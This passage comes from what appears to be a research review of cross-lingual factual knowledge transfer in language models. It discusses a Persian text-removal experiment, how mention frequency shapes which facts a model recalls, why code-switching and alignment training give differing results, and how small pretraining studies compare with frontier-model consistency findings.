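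|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Full text | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and object | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Those sentences replaced by neutral ones | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |
| Similar amount removed at random, facts kept | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

(All figures are accuracy in Persian.)

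The fourth row is the main test. With every mention of the subject removed, the model correctly answered 39.9% of the facts it got right in English and 24.4% of the others, a difference of 15.5 points. Without Persian training, the difference was only 3.4 points, which suggests that the facts known in English aren't just easier to guess and that some knowledge did transfer from English.

If the model guesses right 26% of the time when a fact hasn't transferred, the 39.9% implies that about 19% of the facts it got right in English transferred to Persian. The true share is probably higher, because some of the correct English answers were also guesses, so the model had no fact to transfer. Even a model trained only on Persian got 32.8% of the English questions right.

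Among the facts the model got wrong in English, 30.1% were still correct in another language after only the sentences that name both subject and object were removed. Those answers can't easily have come from English. The researchers suspect the model pieced them together from neighbouring sentences in the same document. Earlier studies that counted a fact as absent because no single sentence stated it may therefore have overestimated transfer. The random removal shows that losing 8% of the text does no harm by itself.

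Accuracy fell after training on the neutral sentences, which give only the subject's Persian name. It should have risen if the obstacle was an unfamiliar name. The researchers suggest that the model built a shallow representation from the Persian sentences alone, or that thousands of near-identical sentences damaged its training. Either way, seeing a name doesn't connect it with what the model knows. To make that connection, the model may need text that puts the Persian name next to the English one.

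### How often the model has read about it

Transfer in the Persian experiment depended strongly on how often the English training text mentioned the subject. There was almost no transfer for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions. For those with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, 46 to 51% of the facts known in English were also right in Persian. Even for subjects with 1 to 10 million English mentions, training on the full Persian text helped a lot, and a model trained that way reached 82%.

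The researchers say transfer accounts for most of the performance on subjects with 100,000 to 1 million mentions in Persian, because accuracy is 49% without any Persian mentions and 73% with them. But after subtracting the 26% floor, transfer accounts for about 23 of the remaining 47 points, and Persian text accounts for the other 24.

Frequency may also explain why facts about Iranian people and places rarely transferred. The median Persian-related subject appears 284 times in the English text, compared with 196,000 for the other subjects. The transfer score for these facts was 25.0%, but the percentages imply that this is only 6 of the 24 facts the model got right in English. That sample is too small to say much about Persian topics in particular.

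The invented facts may also have transferred poorly because the models saw them too few times. Gaber and colleagues never showed a model any fact more than 1,000 times per language. A mention of Einstein isn't the same as an exposure to one fact about him, but 1,000 is in the range where the Persian experiment also finds little transfer. Nobody has tested whether an invented fact would transfer to another language after 100,000 exposures.

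*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* examines the effect of frequency without changing the training text. It tests checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-7B, a mainly English model, on 1,197 of the KLAR facts in 12 languages. For each fact, the researchers counted the documents in which the subject and object appear together. The logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a right answer. The researchers interpret this as the model acquiring facts mainly from frequent text, in every language, and to a limited extent through transfer from English.

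The 0.93 overstates how well frequency predicts whether the model will recall any single fact, because the probability of a right answer has to be calculated by averaging over groups of facts. Using a frequency threshold for each language, the researchers correctly predicted whether the model would recall a fact for 60% of the facts in Spanish and 84% in Greek.

The model still correctly recalled 209 facts that fell below the threshold in Arabic and 330 in Russian, but only 7 in English. The researchers attribute most of the non-English cases to transfer from English, largely early in training, and find that it mostly affects relations involving names. But the Arabic and Russian counts are upper limits on the number of facts learned through transfer. The Arabic threshold is 3,485 documents, so a fact below it may still appear in thousands of Arabic texts. The document counts also can't separate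 languages that spell names alike, because a document that mentions France and Paris could be in English or French.

The timing is consistent with a difference between scripts. Accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean stopped improving within the first 2,000 training steps, while accuracy in French, Spanish, Catalan and Turkish kept improving for much longer. Turkish is unrelated to the other three languages in that group but shares their Latin alphabet. Accuracy also levelled off early in Greek, which is distantly related to French, Spanish and Catalan but has its own alphabet.

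### Why training remedies disagree

Mixing languages within a text, or code-switching, should teach a model which words correspond. So should alignment training, which adds a penalty when the internal vectors for matching text in two languages differ. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) report that both methods clearly improve consistency, especially for languages with non-Latin scripts. Gaber and colleagues tried versions of both and got at most 2.2% and 2.5% transfer between English and Arabic. The sizes of the effects aren't comparable, because the two papers tested different things:

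| | Ai and colleagues | Gaber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Existing multilingual models that fill in missing words | New models trained from scratch on two languages |
| Facts | Real, possibly read in many languages | Invented, with known exposures |
| Question | English sentence with a foreign name as its subject | Whole question in one language |
| Score | Similarity of the model's top outputs with either name | Accuracy gained per exposure |

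The form of the question probably matters most. Ai and colleagues take an English sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replace "Paris" with its Arabic or Tamil name. The model only has to match the name, and it can then recall the fact as it would in English. Code-switching trains the model on this kind of mixed sentence. Their score also goes up when outputs are similar, whether or not they are right. The improvement is good evidence that the training helps with entity alignment, but it could happen without facts transferring from one language to another.

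Gaber and colleagues deliberately kept the invented facts out of the mixed and aligned texts, because in practice developers would have such material for only a small part of a model's training text. The two names of an invented thing, such as "Arqous" and its Arabic spelling, therefore never appeared together. A model would have to match the names by their letters and then apply what it learned from the Arabic texts. This is a fair test of whether learning to match ordinary words carries over to new facts, and in these models it did not. The experiment doesn't show how much the methods would help if the mixed text included the names.

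The quality of the alignment also differs. The method that worked best for Ai and colleagues aligns individual words. Gaber and colleagues cut an English document and its Arabic translation into the same number of chunks and assumed that chunks in the same position match, but many four-word chunks won't match.

Code-switching in pretraining can still help. Between the two copies of English, the same approach raised transfer to 71.8%, again with the invented facts kept out of the mixed text. Word-for-word substitution is exact between those copies but only approximate for Arabic.

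The number of languages may also matter. Howe and Wingate trained models to translate between their copies of English. Even with two copies, the models learned to translate almost perfectly, but this didn't help them with ordinary text. With eight copies, the error dropped suddenly once there was enough translation data. In a model with about a billion parameters, this happened when translation pairs made up half of the training data. With stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, the drop appeared with only six copies.

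Their alignment training followed a similar pattern, recovering over 80% of the loss with six or eight copies, 26% with four and none with two. The result with two is less certain, because the gap shrank by roughly 40% in an appendix experiment that gave the model 512 mismatched texts to tell apart at each step instead of 32. Still, if the pattern holds for real languages, experiments with two languages will underestimate how much these methods help a model that learns dozens.

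The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Both found that spelling words in Latin letters doesn't help. Ai and colleagues also compared models with vocabularies of about 250,000 and 900,000 tokens. The model with the larger vocabulary was slightly more consistent, even though the languages shared fewer tokens. This is compatible with shared tokens being important, because a larger vocabulary has more whole words, which are easier to match by meaning than fragments. Gaber and colleagues also found that shared tokens help only when their meanings match.

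Training after pretraining had mixed effects. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, added little consistency in the tests by Ai and colleagues and none for Llama 3.1 8B. The reinforcement learning in *PolyFact* raised accuracy even on facts the training hadn't covered. Gaber and colleagues argue that such training can only restore access to knowledge and can't recover the capacity a model has already used to store a fact twice.

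### Can this be true of frontier models?

Piratla and colleagues estimate that for about 90% of questions, frontier models' answers in other languages centre on the same answer as in the source language. If pretraining kept facts in different languages as separate as Gaber and colleagues report, a model trained on a fact only in Hindi should have little information for answering a question about it in Hebrew.

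A difference in confidence can't reconcile the two results. Sampled answers vary when a model is unsure, but Gaber and colleagues take the option with the highest probability, so a weak preference for celery counts as much as a strong one. The Persian experiment also takes the top option. If the small models' errors were unbiased in the sense of Piratla and colleagues, the top option would be the same in both languages and transfer would be close to 100%. In these models, the right answer is usually not the top option in the second language, so the difference between the results must come from the models, the facts or the way of counting.

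Reasoning explains part of the difference. The small models all answer in a single pass, while the models that Piratla and colleagues tested can restate a question in another language before answering. But even with thinking switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept more than two-thirds of its source-language accuracy on ECLeKTic, whereas knowledge in the small models was almost completely separated by language.

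The effect of scale is harder to judge. Going from 360 million to 7 billion parameters made no clear difference in any of the comparisons by Gaber and colleagues, and none at all in the one between two copies of English. But these experiments may have been too small to show an effect. Frontier models are much larger and are trained on far more than the 140 billion tokens used there, and in the Qwen 2.5 models, transfer on ECLeKTic improved up to 14 billion parameters.

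The small experiments probably understate the importance of parallel text. Gaber and colleagues trained no model on the same document in both English and Arabic. Real web text includes translations, bilingual pages and articles that give a foreign name in its original script. Such text can link the forms of a name across languages, and it can also state the fact itself in a second language. Some of the agreement that Piratla and colleagues found may therefore come from models learning a fact separately in each language rather than from transfer, as with the ECLeKTic question about Pavagadh.

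The order of learning may matter even more. When Guo and colleagues taught finished models about new events in one language, transfer was well above anything in the experiments with Arabic, even after a correction for guessing. Those models are hardly bigger than the largest one that Gaber and colleagues trained. The main difference is that they had already learned the languages before they were trained on the facts. In the pretraining experiments, the model was still learning both languages when it was trained on the facts, so early exposures had no shared representation to build on. The comparison isn't clean, because the new events involved films and sports teams whose names the models may already have known. Transfer to Japanese and Mandarin was also weaker.

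The measures also differ in what counts as knowledge. The 90% includes questions that a model can't answer in any language. The Persian transfer score starts from the facts a model gets right in English, some of which it gets right by luck. CL_eq instead compares gains from exposure, so a fact the model learned well in both languages from separate texts adds nothing to the score. Piratla and colleagues would count that fact as a success.

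A frontier model that gives the same answer in Hindi and Hebrew could therefore still have learned many of its common facts separately in each language. A developer could test this by adding invented facts in one language near the end of a large model's training. For some of these facts, the developer would also add a text that gives the name in both scripts. The developer would then sample repeated answers in the other language, with thinking on and off.
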